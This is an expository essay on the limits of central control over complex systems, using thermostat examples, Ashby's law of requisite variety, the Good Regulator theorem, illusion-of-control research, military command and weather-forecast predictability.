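# Is total control over complex systems an illusion? The limits of central steering in war and engineering

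## What total control would mean, and the argument that it is impossible

Total control is the idea that a single centre, given enough information and means to act, could keep a whole system on course whatever happened to it. Commanders, engineers and regulators have all hoped for something like it. Several fields examine whether it is possible, including control theory (the mathematics of making a machine's output behave as its designer wants), cybernetics (the wider study of control and communication in machines, animals and organisations) and the sociology of technology. *Governance of complex systems* (Weyer, Adelt and Hoffmann, 2015), a review of the sociological research, divides researchers into sceptics, who think that complex systems largely cannot be steered, and cautious optimists. Most of the optimists look to self-organisation and shared decisions, so even they seldom defend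 control by a single centre.

Practitioners have taken the ideal more seriously. The military historian Martin van Creveld, in *Command in War* (1985), described the history of command as "an endless quest for certainty", including certainty about the state and intentions of the enemy's forces. An article on the military affairs site Wavell Room (2023) repeats the phrase in a complaint that nobody has explained what "command and control" is supposed to achieve. Vego (2012), in *Science vs. the Art of War*, traces the quest to a general human discomfort with uncertainty and adds that armies have wanted to know in advance how the enemy would react to their moves. McMaster (2003), then a lieutenant colonel in the US Army, argued in *Crack in the Foundation* that much of American defence planning rested on the unfounded belief that information technology would lift the "fog of war" and bring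 something close to certainty.

The engineering counterpart is a single control room, where one team sees every reading on a wall of displays and has a switch for everything in the field. But in aviation and power grids, Weyer and colleagues typically find three layers, with operational control at the bottom, regulation above it, and negotiation between interested parties at the top. The ideal control room would combine all three.

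### The control loop

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control before discussing how people might lose it. Its example is an office building that must be kept at 20 °C, give or take two degrees. In the paper's terms, this requires sensing (a way to measure the temperature), decision-making (a way to choose a response) and intervention (a way to add or remove heat). Together they form a control loop, because each new round of sensing also picks up the effect of the last intervention. If the thermometer reads 17 °C, the thermostat switches the boiler on, then switches it off when the reading reaches 20 °C.

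This kind of control, called feedback, corrects a deviation after it has appeared. Its great advantage is that the thermostat can work without information about why the room is cold. A frost, an open window and a broken pane all lower the measured temperature, and more heat helps in each case. The disadvantage is that the room has to cool before the thermostat can respond.

Anticipation (engineers say feedforward) avoids that problem. If the forecast is for a hard frost at six in the morning, the caretaker can fire up the boiler at four, and the staff never notice the frost. But this works only when the forecast is right, and only for the kinds of trouble somebody thought to forecast. A caretaker who relies on weather reports alone won't correct for the open window. The two methods work well together, with the forecast guiding most of the heating and the thermostat correcting the remaining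 error.

Steering can also be central or local. Under central steering, a computer in the basement receives the readings from every room and sets every radiator. Under local steering, each radiator has its own thermostatic valve, which responds only to its own room. Either arrangement can use feedback or anticipation. The computer may only react to readings, while an office worker who turns up her radiator because she heard the forecast is anticipating locally. Central steering has the advantage when rooms compete, for instance when the boiler cannot heat them all, while local valves work better when the trouble is confined to one room and the wire to the basement is slow or broken.

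### What control is, and three things that resemble it

Chin and colleagues define control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them, where the goals are "not a foregone conclusion". They define a goal as a state of the world that someone wants, or a set of such states, such as any temperature from 18 to 22 °C. An honest lottery player lacks control over winning because they cannot do it reliably. Nobody controls the sunrise either, although the goal of having the sun come up tomorrow is reliably met, because it will come up whatever anyone does.

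Whoever is in control must meet four requirements:

- They can set goals and reset them when circumstances change. If the building stands empty over Christmas, 20 °C is no longer worth paying for.
- They have a working control loop. A thermometer fixed above the photocopier breaks it at the sensing end, a seized valve at the other.
- They have enough capacity to counter what the environment throws at them, which Chin and colleagues take from the cybernetician W. Ross Ashby's law of requisite variety. Capacity includes speed as well as strength: a heating system that measures the temperature once a year fails however large its boiler. And what counts is the capacity that the system will really use. A powerful boiler that someone has configured never to run at full output is, for this purpose, a smaller boiler.
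- The parts pursue goals that fit the goal of the whole, at least where they meet. Tenants who open their windows for fresh air can defeat a perfectly good heating plant.

Control in this sense comes in degrees, and it is always someone's control over something at a particular level. Chin and colleagues mention a shepherd who, with a dog, moves the flock where he wants it without directing each sheep. He controls the flock's position, and for most purposes he has no reason to control where each animal steps.

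Weyer and colleagues define control as any intentional intervention that aims at an intended effect, whether or not the effect follows. This is broader than the usual definitions in engineering and stricter than some in sociology. By this definition, a general whose orders all fail is still exercising control. A stricter definition, which requires the intended effect to follow, is better for asking whether control can be total, since nobody disputes that people can try.

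Influence falls short of control because it does not reliably achieve a chosen goal. Steering by incentives is hard to classify. A delivery company, another of Chin and colleagues' examples, sets routes and pays bonuses, but its drivers could always do otherwise. If the parcels reliably arrive on time, the company controls delivery but only influences how its drivers take a corner. Watson and Brezovec (2025), whom Chin and colleagues discuss, would not call even this control. They hold that an outsider can "perturb" a social system but never command it, so control is a collapsing fantasy. Chin and colleagues reply that the recommended alternative, watching how a system operates and shaping its conditions, is very close to what they themselves mean by control. Much of this disagreement is therefore about the word "control". The remaining question is how reliably such shaping works, and for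 which goals.

Prediction and control can each occur without the other, since astronomers predict eclipses they cannot control and a thermostat can regulate temperature without forecasting it. The two are harder to tell apart when nothing disturbs the system. If a building stays at 20 °C through a mild week without the boiler firing, a forecaster with no access to the boiler could have the same record as the caretaker. The caretaker was still in control if the control loop was running and would have fired the boiler had the temperature dropped, because leaving the boiler off is one of the loop's possible actions. A good record therefore shows control only if something tested it, so quiet periods are poor evidence that anyone controls a system.

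Armies often define control as formal authority, the right to decide. Chin and colleagues cite one military definition that equates control with the authority a commander exercises over part of what subordinate organisations do. But authority doesn't always give control. Suppose a building manager has the sole right to overrule any radiator setting, but learns of the settings only from a report every Friday. She has full authority over Tuesday's temperature but no control over it. She may have quite a lot of control over the average temperature for the winter, because a weekly correction is fast enough for that. Whether authority amounts to control depends on how quickly the situation changes compared with how quickly the person in charge can respond.

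### Total control, on a strict reading and a weak one

Total control means keeping every outcome that matters on goal under every possible disturbance. A disturbance is any event that would push an outcome off goal if nobody countered it. Disturbances come from the environment, which includes everything the controller does not choose.

A little notation shows where such control can break down. Let *D* be the set of disturbances that could occur and *G* the set of acceptable outcomes. When a disturbance *d* strikes, the controller knows something about it by the time it has to act; call this *s*(*d*). It then follows some rule *r* that turns what it knows into an action, and the disturbance and the action together produce an outcome *f*. The controller has total control if

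*f*(*d*, *r*(*s*(*d*))) lies in *G* for every *d* in *D*.

Control can fail because no available action would work. Say the building loses 2 kilowatts of heat for every degree by which it is warmer than the air outside, and the boiler delivers at most 50 kilowatts. The boiler can then keep the rooms at most 25 degrees warmer than the outdoor air. It can hold 20 °C until the outdoor temperature falls below −5 °C, and the lower limit of 18 °C until it falls below −7 °C. In a long spell at −15 °C, the rooms will cool to 10 °C however well the thermostat controls the boiler.

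It can also fail when a good action existed but the controller had no way to pick it. Suppose the thermometer shows 17 °C on a cold night, and shows 17 °C again when a heating pipe has burst. The controller should send more hot water in the first case and shut the water off in the second. If the controller in the basement receives only the thermometer reading, *s*(*d*) is the same in both cases, so any rule will choose the same action for both and be wrong in one. A larger boiler would not help, because the controller is missing information that has to come from another sensor or a person in the room.

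How demanding total control is depends on how large *D* and *G* are. On the strictest reading, *D* contains everything physically possible and the goals cover every detail, which makes total control obviously impossible. Chin and colleagues give the reasons: one can never be absolutely certain of reaching a goal, any control loop may be badly designed or break down, no system can counter every possible state of its environment, and anyone who works through other people gives them some control. For example, no manager could keep the office temperature steady through a gas explosion next door. If the sceptics meant only that control of this kind is impossible, they would be right, but the point would be unimportant.

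On a weak reading of total control, *D* is the ordinary winter weather of one city and the goal is to keep one temperature within a four-degree band. A working thermostat with a large enough boiler does this every day, so total control in this sense is not an illusion. Anyone who claims that total control is always impossible has to explain why the thermostat is not a counterexample, and the only explanation is that it faces a short list of disturbances and has one goal that is easy to measure.

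The useful dispute is about the cases in between, where a system has many goals that people seriously care about, such as keeping a city supplied with power or an army out of encirclement, and faces every disturbance that could realistically occur, including those nobody has listed. The answer depends heavily on which goals count as important and which disturbances count as realistic, and both sides can abuse these judgments. A defender of central steering can always rescue the ideal afterwards by ruling that whatever went wrong was outside the range of reasonable disturbances, and a critic can always refute it by including something as unlikely as an asteroid strike. A fair test has to fix both the goals and the disturbances before anyone looks at the results, which is easier for a boiler than for a military campaign.

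War adds a complication that heating lacks, because an enemy can adapt to the controller and the weather cannot. In *The Varieties Of The Technological Control Problem*, the essayist Elkus recalls a distinction that Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, drew between a demon that lashes out at random and one that adapts its play like an opponent in a game. The adaptive demon is more dangerous, and it does not need a human mind. The possible moves only have to be known and ranked by some score, and the player has to adjust its moves to score higher. Which disturbances are likely then depends on the controller's own rule *r*, because the opponent looks for the ones that the rule handles worst. An enemy may find in the first week a gap that the weather would expose once in fifty years.

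### An illusion, or a goal not yet reached

An army that wants certainty and lacks it has an unmet goal, as does a hospital that wants no infections. Calling that goal an illusion adds two claims. The first is that the improvements people count on, such as more sensors, faster links and better computers, cannot close the gap, however advanced they become. The second is that people believe they have closed it or are about to.

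The structural part of the argument is harder to establish than it looks. If each new sensor removes half of the remaining uncertainty, one can approach total control as closely as resources allow, and "illusion" is too harsh a word. The word fits if the uncertainty doesn't shrink, either because the system grows more complicated as fast as the sensors improve or because the enemy adapts to them. One has to check which case applies to each particular system.

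Psychologists have studied this belief since Ellen Langer's experiments of 1975. In the best known, some people chose their own lottery ticket and others received one at random. All the tickets had the same chance of winning. When the experimenter later offered to buy the tickets back, those who had chosen were twice as likely to refuse, and they asked for $8.67 on average, against $1.96 for the others, according to the summary in *Illusion of Control or Passive Superstition?* (Monson, James and colleagues, 2024). In another experiment, which Clark and Wohl (2021) describe, some people got their ticket in stages over several days and others got it all at once. On the day of the draw, everyone could swap their ticket for one in a lottery with plainly better odds. In the more involved group, 64% kept the original ticket, against 32% of the others. Langer concluded that choice, involvement,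 competition and familiarity lead people to treat matters of chance as matters of skill.

The part about choice has not held up well. *The illusion of the illusion of control* (2015), a post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, points to a 1995 paper by Kühberger and others, who tried four times to reproduce this kind of result and failed. Klusowski, Small and Simmons (2021) then ran 17 experiments with 10,825 people, expecting a robust effect. In the first experiment, people who picked their own numbers rated their chance of winning at 5.49 on a nine-point scale, and people who were given numbers rated it at 5.45. In a later one, both groups bet an average of 21 cents out of 50. Klusowski and colleagues point out that Langer's ticket holders may have liked the ticket they picked, or dreaded the regret of selling a winner. Choice may also reveal an illusion that people already had, rather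 than cause one. Some people believe from the start that, say, the middle ticket is luckier. They take it if they can choose, and then report a high chance of winning, but if they are given a random ticket they mostly end up with a different one and report nothing unusual.

Monson and colleagues repeated the last of the 17 experiments, asking 3,064 people how likely each of three boxes was to contain a prize. About 22% gave unequal odds, both among people who had picked a box themselves and among those who had not. Those who gave unequal odds tended to be more superstitious. *Outcome sequences and illusion of control* (Eben, Chen and colleagues, 2022) did replicate a related effect, in which a run of early wins makes people think they are better at predicting coin tosses, though the effect was smaller than in the original 1975 study.

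A different objection matters more for commanders and engineers, who have some control. People have no control over a lottery, so any error they make about their control over it must be an overestimate. Gino, Sharek and Moore (2011), in *Keeping the illusion of control under control*, studied situations where people did have an effect. According to a blog post by Collins, also called *The illusion of the illusion of control*, people clicked a mouse to change the colour of a screen, and the click worked 0%, 15%, 85% or 100% of the time. They overestimated their control at 0% and 15%, underestimated it at 85%, and judged it correctly only at 100%. Gino and colleagues conclude that people estimate their control imperfectly, and that earlier research found only overestimates because it looked only where control was low. The data need a caveat because Gino handled all the data files for this paper,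 according to Don Moore on Many Co-Authors, a website where Francesca Gino's co-authors record where the data in their joint papers came from. Moore also reports that a direct replication of the second of the paper's three studies largely gave the original results.

The psychological research suggests that people's feeling of control, whether high or low, is a poor measure of the control they have, and that someone with a lot of control over a system may well underestimate it. It therefore does not show that people generally tend to believe in total control. It also studied individuals facing lotteries and on-screen tasks, which are very different from the work of a headquarters staff. McMaster's complaint about American defence planning is better evidence that an institution can believe in total control, because it concerns what planners assumed when they designed a force. Whether such a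 belief is false still depends on the structural part of the argument.

### The argument in four premises

The case against total control by a centre goes as follows.

1. Total control needs a fitting response to every disturbance that could push an important outcome off goal.
2. Nobody can anticipate all of those disturbances.
3. A centre cannot make up for this by reacting, because knowledge of a disturbance reaches it late and incomplete.
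4. The resulting gap causes serious failures.

The claim that control requires a response to everything (1) is nearly true by definition, but "response" has to include doing nothing. Thick walls can keep a house warm through a cold night without anyone adjusting the heating. A designer can therefore build slack into the system so that the controller has fewer disturbances to counter. This is often cheaper than giving the controller more responses.

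The claim that nobody can foresee everything (2) proves very little by itself. Uncertainty about the future does not alone make control impossible, because feedback can handle causes that nobody predicted, as long as a sensor detects their effects and a standard remedy works. A thermostat, for example, can handle open windows, frosts and broken panes without any prediction.

The argument therefore depends heavily on the premise about what the centre can know in time (3). This premise is empirical, and it compares how fast a disturbance does harm with how fast information reaches the centre. A large building takes hours to cool and a reading reaches the basement in less than a second, so the premise is false for ordinary cold. It may well be true for the burst pipe, because the water does its damage in minutes and the reading in the basement looks like one from a chilly night. The same centre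 can be fast enough and well enough informed to handle one disturbance but not another.

Given those three premises, a centre lacks total control if even one unforeseen disturbance outpaces its response, because total control must cover every disturbance. This conclusion is easy to reach, but it establishes little. A railway whose controllers lose control for ten minutes every decade does not have total control, but its passengers have no reason to worry. The argument matters in practice only when combined with the claim about serious failures (4), which needs a different kind of evidence: actual disasters shown to have been caused by the gap and not by something more ordinary, such as poor maintenance or a bad plan.

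The centre's inability to control everything does not imply that it should delegate, though many people draw that conclusion. Local decision-makers cannot anticipate everything either, and they too run out of responses. Of the four premises, only the one about late and incomplete knowledge applies specifically to the centre, and local decision-makers, though closer to the trouble, may see less of the whole system. When the outdoor temperature falls to −15 °C, every radiator valve in the office building opens fully, which is the correct response for its own room. The rooms nearest the boiler may then stay warm while the top floor freezes, whereas a computer in the basement could have shared out the heat.

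Anyone defending delegation would have to show that local decision-makers handle the same disturbances better than a central controller would, even after counting the harm done when their decisions conflict. Weyer and colleagues warn that anyone who declares one mode of governance superior bears a heavy burden of proof. They expect mixtures of central control and mutual adjustment almost everywhere, so a good or bad result can rarely be attributed to either alone. They also cite Duit and others, who complained in 2010 that researchers had very little systematic knowledge of how different arrangements cope with different kinds of complex change.

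## Why a controller needs enough different responses

A press photographer with twenty subjects, each at a different distance and in different light, needs a camera with at least twenty settings to make all the negatives equally sharp and dense. Ashby (1956) gives this example in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* and admits that his law of requisite variety is hardly worth stating in cases this simple. The law is the most exact form of the premise that total control needs a fitting response to every disturbance. It is useful because it gives the minimum number of responses that could be enough, which is often far below the number of disturbances.

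### Ashby's table game

Ashby imagines two players looking at the same table. D, who stands for the environment, picks a row. R, the controller, sees that row and then picks a column. The entry where they cross is the outcome. In Ashby's first table, every row contains an *a*, a *b* and a *c*, so R can get any of the three whichever row D picks. In another table, R can always get an *a* but never a *c*, because the table contains no *c*.

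Suppose a cold snap would leave the rooms in the office building anywhere from 1 to 12 degrees below 20 °C, in whole degrees. The boiler has three settings, which add 2, 6 or 10 degrees, and the caretaker knows how severe the cold snap will be before choosing one. The entries are the resulting room temperatures in °C.

| Cooling from the cold snap | Low (+2) | Middle (+6) | High (+10) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
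| 1 | 21 | 25 | 29 |
| 2 | 20 | 24 | 28 |
| 3 | 19 | 23 | 27 |
| 4 | 18 | 22 | 26 |
| 5 | 17 | 21 | 25 |
| 6 | 16 | 20 | 24 |
| 7 | 15 | 19 | 23 |
| 8 | 14 | 18 | 22 |
| 9 | 13 | 17 | 21 |
| 10 | 12 | 16 | 20 |
| 11 | 11 | 15 | 19 |
| 12 | 10 | 14 | 18 |

If the caretaker uses the low setting for the first four rows, the middle one for the next four and the high one for the rest, the rooms always end up at 18, 19, 20 or 21 °C. No other way of using the three settings could produce fewer than four temperatures. Each temperature appears at most once in each of the three columns, so at most three cold snaps can end at the same temperature. Twelve cold snaps therefore lead to at least 12 ÷ 3 = 4 different temperatures. In general, if a table has *r* rows, *c* columns and no repeats within a column, choosing one entry from each row gives at least *r*/*c* different outcomes.

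A wider tolerance can reduce the number of responses a controller needs. If the goal is to keep the rooms between 18 and 22 °C, three settings give total control over these cold snaps, because the four remaining outcomes fit within the band's five whole-degree temperatures. With two settings, at least six temperatures would remain, so some cold snap would push the rooms out of the band. If the goal were exactly 20 °C, the boiler would need twelve settings.

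Having enough responses doesn't guarantee success, because the law only sets a minimum number of outcomes. Settings that add 0, 1 and 2 degrees could also reduce the outcomes to four, but these would be 19, 16, 13 and 10 °C. One of Ashby's own tables has nine rows and three columns, so the minimum is three outcomes, but its entries are arranged so that even the best choices leave five.

Ashby calls the number of distinct states its variety, and usually counts it in bits (logarithms to base 2), which turns the division into a subtraction:

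*V*(*O*) ≥ *V*(*D*) − *V*(*R*)

Measured in bits, the variety of the outcomes is at least the variety of the disturbances minus the variety of the responses. Twelve disturbances have a variety of about 3.58 bits and three responses have about 1.58 bits. The remaining 2 bits correspond to the four temperatures. When some disturbances are more likely than others, Ashby replaces the counts with entropy, which measures the average uncertainty about which state will occur. The inequality has the same form, but a controller that responds to the same disturbance in different ways at different times wastes some of its variety.

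The result assumes that R knows D's move before replying, that the table stays the same throughout and, most importantly, that under any one response every disturbance leads to a different outcome. A real system may not meet these assumptions. Ashby himself relaxes the last one and shows that if each outcome occurs *k* times in a column, the minimum falls by log *k*. In the heating example, if each temperature occurred four times in every column, three settings might be enough to keep the rooms at a single temperature.

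The law is a theorem about rectangular tables, so nobody can break it by inventing a better machine. Ashby compares it to the fact that four objects can form a square and three cannot, and writes that it "owes nothing to experiment". Dewhurst (1991), in *The Status of Requisite Variety*, calls it "a limited tautology" and warns that designers who take it for an empirical truth may miss other options. These views are compatible, because the theorem is certain but only observation can establish what a particular system's table looks like and how many repeats it contains.

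### What the controller has to know

A controller with plenty of responses still needs some way of choosing among them. Touchette and Lloyd (2000), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, worked out how much the necessary information is worth. They measure a controller's effect by how much uncertainty about the system's state it removes, in bits. An open-loop controller acts without looking at the system, and a closed-loop controller looks first. Their theorem is

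Δ*H*(closed) ≤ Δ*H*(open) + *I*

where *I* is the information the controller has gained about the system's state. Each bit of it can remove at most one bit of uncertainty beyond what the best blind action would have removed.

Their simplest example is a system with two states and a controller that can either leave it alone or flip it, such as a lamp that is equally likely to be on or off and a button that toggles it. Pressing the button without seeing the lamp gains nothing. Seeing the lamp provides one bit of information, which is enough to make sure that it ends up off. If a person instead relies on a colleague's report that is right nine times out of ten, the report is worth about 0.53 bits. The lamp then ends up off nine times out of ten, which reduces the uncertainty about its state by the same 0.53 bits.

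A separate "off" button would make the information unnecessary. Touchette and Lloyd note that the controller needs it only because its two actions rearrange the states, whereas an action that turns several states into one doesn't require knowing which of them the system is in. Knowledge and suitable equipment can therefore partly replace each other, and a controller that knows little may still do well if its actions work from many starting states.

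Touchette and Lloyd describe the ability to limit uncertainty as a prerequisite of control. Control also requires getting the system to the desired state, since a building that is reliably at 10 °C has little uncertainty but is too cold. In a longer paper, *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, they leave controllers that remember, learn or adapt to future work, along with systems that have many interacting parts. A military headquarters learns as it operates and directs thousands of parts, so the theorem doesn't directly apply to it.

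### Whether a good controller has to be a model

*Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System* (Conant and Ashby, 1970) presents a much more modest theorem than its title suggests. Taken literally, the title means that anyone who wants to control a city needs something like a copy of it, which would make total control look hopeless.

Conant and Ashby consider a system that can be in various states, a regulator that acts in each state, and an outcome that depends on both. They count regulation as successful when the entropy of the outcome is as low as possible. Suppose that in one state the regulator sometimes produces outcome *x* and sometimes outcome *y*. Shifting towards whichever is more common overall would make the distribution of outcomes more uneven and so lower its entropy. A regulator that has reached the minimum must therefore produce the same outcome every time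 the system is in that state. It may still alternate between two actions that lead to the same outcome, but sticking to one is simpler and works equally well, so the simplest of the best regulators has one fixed action for each state.

That is all "model" means in the proof. A card listing the right boiler setting for each cold snap would qualify, even though it contains nothing about walls, windows or radiators.

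Conant and Ashby concede that some equally successful regulators are not models, and call these "unnecessarily complex". Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) point out in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* that this makes the word "every" in Conant and Ashby's title unjustified. Wentworth (2021) objects in *Fixing the Good Regulator Theorem* that the proof also lets the regulator see the system's state directly, so a device that merely copied its input would count as a model. A reader of his post added that low entropy need not be good. If a city's streets tend to fill with garbage, a regulator that does nothing gets a perfectly predictable result and so counts as good. Wentworth replied that one can define the outcome so that low entropy coincides with what people want, but he agreed that the original proof doesn't cover this.

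Virgo and colleagues keep the claim that every successful regulator has a model by redefining "model." They prove that an observer can always interpret such a regulator as having beliefs about its environment and updating them from new sensor input. These beliefs may be trivial, so the theorem also covers simple robots that do their job with no apparent model.

Wentworth asks when a regulator has to contain a model of the system it regulates. A caretaker who inspects a building in the morning, but learns only at noon whether to heat it, air it or evacuate it, has to remember whatever could matter for any of these jobs. Wentworth proves that if the possible jobs are varied enough, a regulator that performs as well as possible and stores no more than it needs to will store exactly the probabilities of the system's possible states, given what it has seen. A headquarters is in a similar position,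 since its staff gather information before they know what they will have to decide. A centre with many changing goals therefore needs a model more than a thermostat does. But the proof concerns the best possible performance, and a controller that only has to stay within a tolerance may manage with much less information.

Conant and Ashby also argue that feedback can never hold an outcome perfectly constant, because it responds only after an error has occurred. In their example, a cow's brain triggers more heat production when its blood cools. Ordinarily, though, the skin senses cold air first, and the body responds before the blood temperature drops. Perfect constancy therefore requires information about the causes of errors and depends on how far a controller can anticipate them. A goal with some tolerance is easier to meet, because small errors don't count as failures.

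### When a few responses are enough

Ashby's arithmetic allows a controller to manage with far fewer responses than there are disturbances in several ways. The simplest is to control fewer outcomes. Ashby uses the term "essential variables" for the quantities that must stay within limits for an organism to survive, and he applies the idea to machines as well. For an automatic pilot, they are the aircraft's yaw, pitch and roll. Gusts, uneven engine thrust and passengers walking about matter only through their effect on these three angles, so two disturbances that change the angles in the same way count as one. The premise still holds, because it covers only disturbances to important outcomes, but it is much easier to satisfy for an autopilot than for a city, whose residents disagree about what is essential.

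Another way is to keep disturbances out. Ashby contrasts a fencer, who wears no armour and has to watch and parry every thrust, with a tortoise, whose shell reduces many kinds of bites and blows to almost nothing without needing information about the attacker. In *The Law of Requisite Variety*, on the Principia Cybernetica Web, Heylighen and Joslyn subtract this buffering as a separate term, *K*, so the outcome variety is at least *V*(*D*) − *V*(*R*) − *K*. They point out that the popular version of the law, which says a controller needs at least as much variety as the disturbances, omits *K* and is false in general. With a shield in place, premise 1 applies only to the disturbances that get through. But someone has to choose the shield in advance with certain dangers in mind, and it may not protect against others, just as thick walls don't protect a house from a burst pipe.

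One response can also answer many disturbances. Ashby has a puzzle about a butler who expects one of three guests. Mr A drinks only sherry or wine, Mrs B only gin or brandy, and Mr C only red wine, brandy or sherry. A bottle of gin and a bottle of sherry are enough, whoever turns up. Heylighen and Joslyn give the example of a bacterium that can only increase or decrease the rate of its random movements, which is normally enough for it to find food and avoid poisons. Two responses can therefore do a lot, but they don't give the bacterium total control, and bacteria still die in enormous numbers.

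A single decision can handle thousands of later disturbances. Ashby considers a water bath that needs warming or cooling 100 times a day, or 36,500 one-bit corrections a year. If its owner can build a thermostat by making, say, 1,000 bits of choices, each of those bits yields about 36 bits of correction in a year. The law still holds because the thermostat makes all 36,500 corrections, using information from the water that never passes through the owner.

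These cases show that a controller does not need a separate response for each disturbance. They are consistent with premise 1, which requires only that some available response fit. That requirement is easier to meet when the system has a remedy that is nearly always safe. A train can safely stop in response to many faults, but an aircraft in mid-air or a hospital's power supply cannot.

Finally, a system may allow control in parts. In *The Architecture of Complexity*, Simon (1962) argued that complex systems often consist of subsystems, which are themselves made of smaller subsystems. He illustrated this with a parable of two watchmakers, Tempus and Hora, whose watches each have about 1,000 parts. Tempus has to start again whenever the telephone interrupts him, while Hora builds stable units of about ten parts and loses only the unit he is working on. If the chance of an interruption is one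 in a hundred for each part added, Tempus takes roughly 4,000 times as long per watch. Simon calls a system nearly decomposable when interactions within its components are much denser and faster than interactions between them (Simon and Mie Augier, quoted in Athenarium's *Stacking dolls, hierarchies, and complex systems*).

In the heating example, a single controller of ten separate office buildings, each with twelve possible cold snaps, would face 12¹⁰ combinations, or about 62 billion. Ten caretakers, each with a twelve-row table, would do exactly as well. Dividing control this way does not reduce the total variety of responses, since each building still needs its three settings, but nobody has to consider all the buildings at once unless they share something, such as a fuel supply that runs short. Premise 1 therefore still holds for the system as a whole, but a controller with an overview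 is necessary only for disturbances that spread from one part to another.

Finding the right parts can be difficult. Understanding Society's *Complex systems* (2011) gives the example of labour unions and corporate political action committees, which strongly affect politics in modern democracies but are not contained within the state and also play a part in other systems. Simon remarked that even in human organisations the formal hierarchy "exists only on paper". The departments on an organisation chart may therefore be a poor guide to how far a problem will spread.

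Ashby's law applies equally to a radiator valve and a computer in the basement, so it gives no reason to prefer local controllers to a central one. In theory, a computer that commands every valve can produce at least as many different responses as all the valves together. Ashby nevertheless used the law to argue that Hitler's control over Germany, commonly called total, amounted to "just 1 man-power" as far as regulation went. He added that this would have to be tested in the future.

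The figure is plausible only for what one man could regulate in person. Ashby himself noted that twenty men who could not keep two thousand rooms at the right temperature and humidity by hand might manage it by maintaining air conditioners. A ruler can similarly appoint officials, who will respond to much that the ruler never hears about. How much of their work counts as the ruler's control depends on whether they pursue the ruler's goals, which the law does not determine.

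## How far the environment can be anticipated

Nobody can anticipate every disturbance, because forecasts can fail in several ways. A small error in measuring the present can grow until the forecast is useless, something can happen that nobody had thought of, or an opponent can study the plan and do whatever it handles worst. Better instruments help with some of these problems much more than with others.

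### Errors that grow

Suppose, to keep things simple, that the weather is a single temperature. A forecaster measures it with an error of *e*₀, and the error in the forecast doubles every *T* days. After *t* days the error is

*e*(*t*) = *e*₀ × 2^(*t*/*T*)

If the forecast stops being useful once the error exceeds some tolerance *E*, the forecast horizon is

*t*\* = *T* × log₂(*E*/*e*₀)

If a temperature forecast starts with an error of 0.01 degrees, the error doubles every day, and the tolerance is 2 degrees, the forecast stays usable for log₂ 200, or about 7.6 days. A thermometer a thousand times more precise adds log₂ 1,000, or almost ten days. Every further ten days takes another factor of a thousand, so extending the original forecast by a month would take a thermometer a billion times more precise.

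The real atmosphere is harder to predict, because small errors grow faster than large ones. A forecast of an individual cloud goes wrong within the hour, while a forecast of a large storm system goes wrong only after days. The meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued in 1969 that this could limit how far ahead forecasts can reach, however good the measurements are. Suppose an error takes eight days to grow tenfold to its full size, four days for the tenfold growth before that, two days for the one before that, and so on. The first tenfold improvement in the instruments then extends the forecast by eight days, the next by four, and all possible improvements together by no more than 16. Meteorologists call this limit the butterfly effect in the strict sense.

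The usual estimate of how far ahead weather can be usefully forecast is two weeks. *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (Vonich and Hakim, 2025) traces this estimate to a 1966 report by Charney and others, who used an early model of the atmosphere in which errors doubled every five days. It also cites a 2019 study which found that cutting today's errors in the starting conditions tenfold would extend useful forecasts for the middle latitudes to only about 15 days.

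Within that limit, forecasts have improved a lot. Peter Bauer and colleagues estimated in *The quiet revolution of numerical weather prediction* (2015) that forecasts for three to ten days ahead had been gaining about a day of range per decade. In 2025 the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) began issuing forecasts from AI models trained on past weather, alongside its older physics-based system. Haiden and Chevallier report in *Forecast performance 2025* that the AI models' medium-range errors are typically 5–15% lower than the older system's, and that the gain for rain is worth half a day to a day of range. ECMWF's *2025 forecast evaluation met with positive feedback* describes forecasting weeks three and four as still very challenging. In September 2026 Google introduced WeatherNext 3, which beat the main American and European physics-based systems in tests of temperature,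 wind and humidity, according to RTTNews' *Google Unveils WeatherNext 3 AI Model For More Accurate Weather Forecasts* (2026). Its rainfall forecasts were 60% better than its predecessor's.

The AI models may do so well because they miss the butterfly effect, the rapid growth of very small errors. Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, argue that the training data leave out the small, fast motions through which errors spread, so the models learn the average influence of those motions without their rapid error growth. They compared versions of the AI model Pangu-Weather that use different time steps. The version that moves 24 hours at a time gave useful forecasts for 9.3 days. In the version that moves one hour at a time, errors grew in a way much closer to what physics predicts, but the forecasts were useful for only 2.0 days. Some of that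 gap may arise because the hourly version reuses its own output 24 times as often, and each pass can add error. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (2026) likewise reports that four recent AI models fail to capture the rapid early growth of very small errors.

Vonich and Hakim's experiment with Google's GraphCast model challenges the two-week limit on weather forecasting, but its results are hard to interpret. They ran the model from dates throughout 2020, compared each forecast with the weather that followed, and repeatedly adjusted the starting conditions to improve the fit. The error at ten days fell by 86%, and some skill remained at 33 days. Forecasters can't make these adjustments in advance, because they depend on the outcome. The same starting conditions reduced Pangu-Weather's error by at most 21%, so a good part of the adjustment probably compensated for GraphCast's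 own faults. If GraphCast, like other AI models, also fails to reproduce the fast growth of small errors, the 33-day result may reflect the model more than the atmosphere.

How far ahead a controller can anticipate its environment also depends on what it needs to know. A caretaker can learn that next week will be cold long before he can learn when a shower will reach the roof. He also needs to judge how far to trust the forecast, which is a separate skill. *AIの台風予報は、どこまで頼りになるか* (中村, 2026) describes an independent test of Google's cyclone model by researchers at the University at Albany. For winds one to five days ahead, the model's error was smaller on average than that of the American hurricane models. But it tended to forecast storms that were too weak and underestimated how much some would rapidly strengthen. The actual wind also fell outside its stated range more often than it should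 have. The researchers tested an older version, and the current one may behave differently.

### Events missing from the list

The economist Frank Knight, in *Risk, Uncertainty and Profit* (1921), distinguished risk, where the odds are known, from uncertainty, where they are not. A champagne maker cannot tell which bottles will burst, but if roughly the same share bursts every year, he can treat the loss as an ordinary cost and add it to the price. Someone launching a new kind of product has no large class of similar cases from which to work out the odds. Knight thought profit was largely the reward for taking on uncertainty.

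A controller that knows what might happen can still prepare without knowing the odds, by looking for a response that works tolerably well in every case. An outcome that nobody has listed is a worse problem, because even this precaution doesn't cover it.

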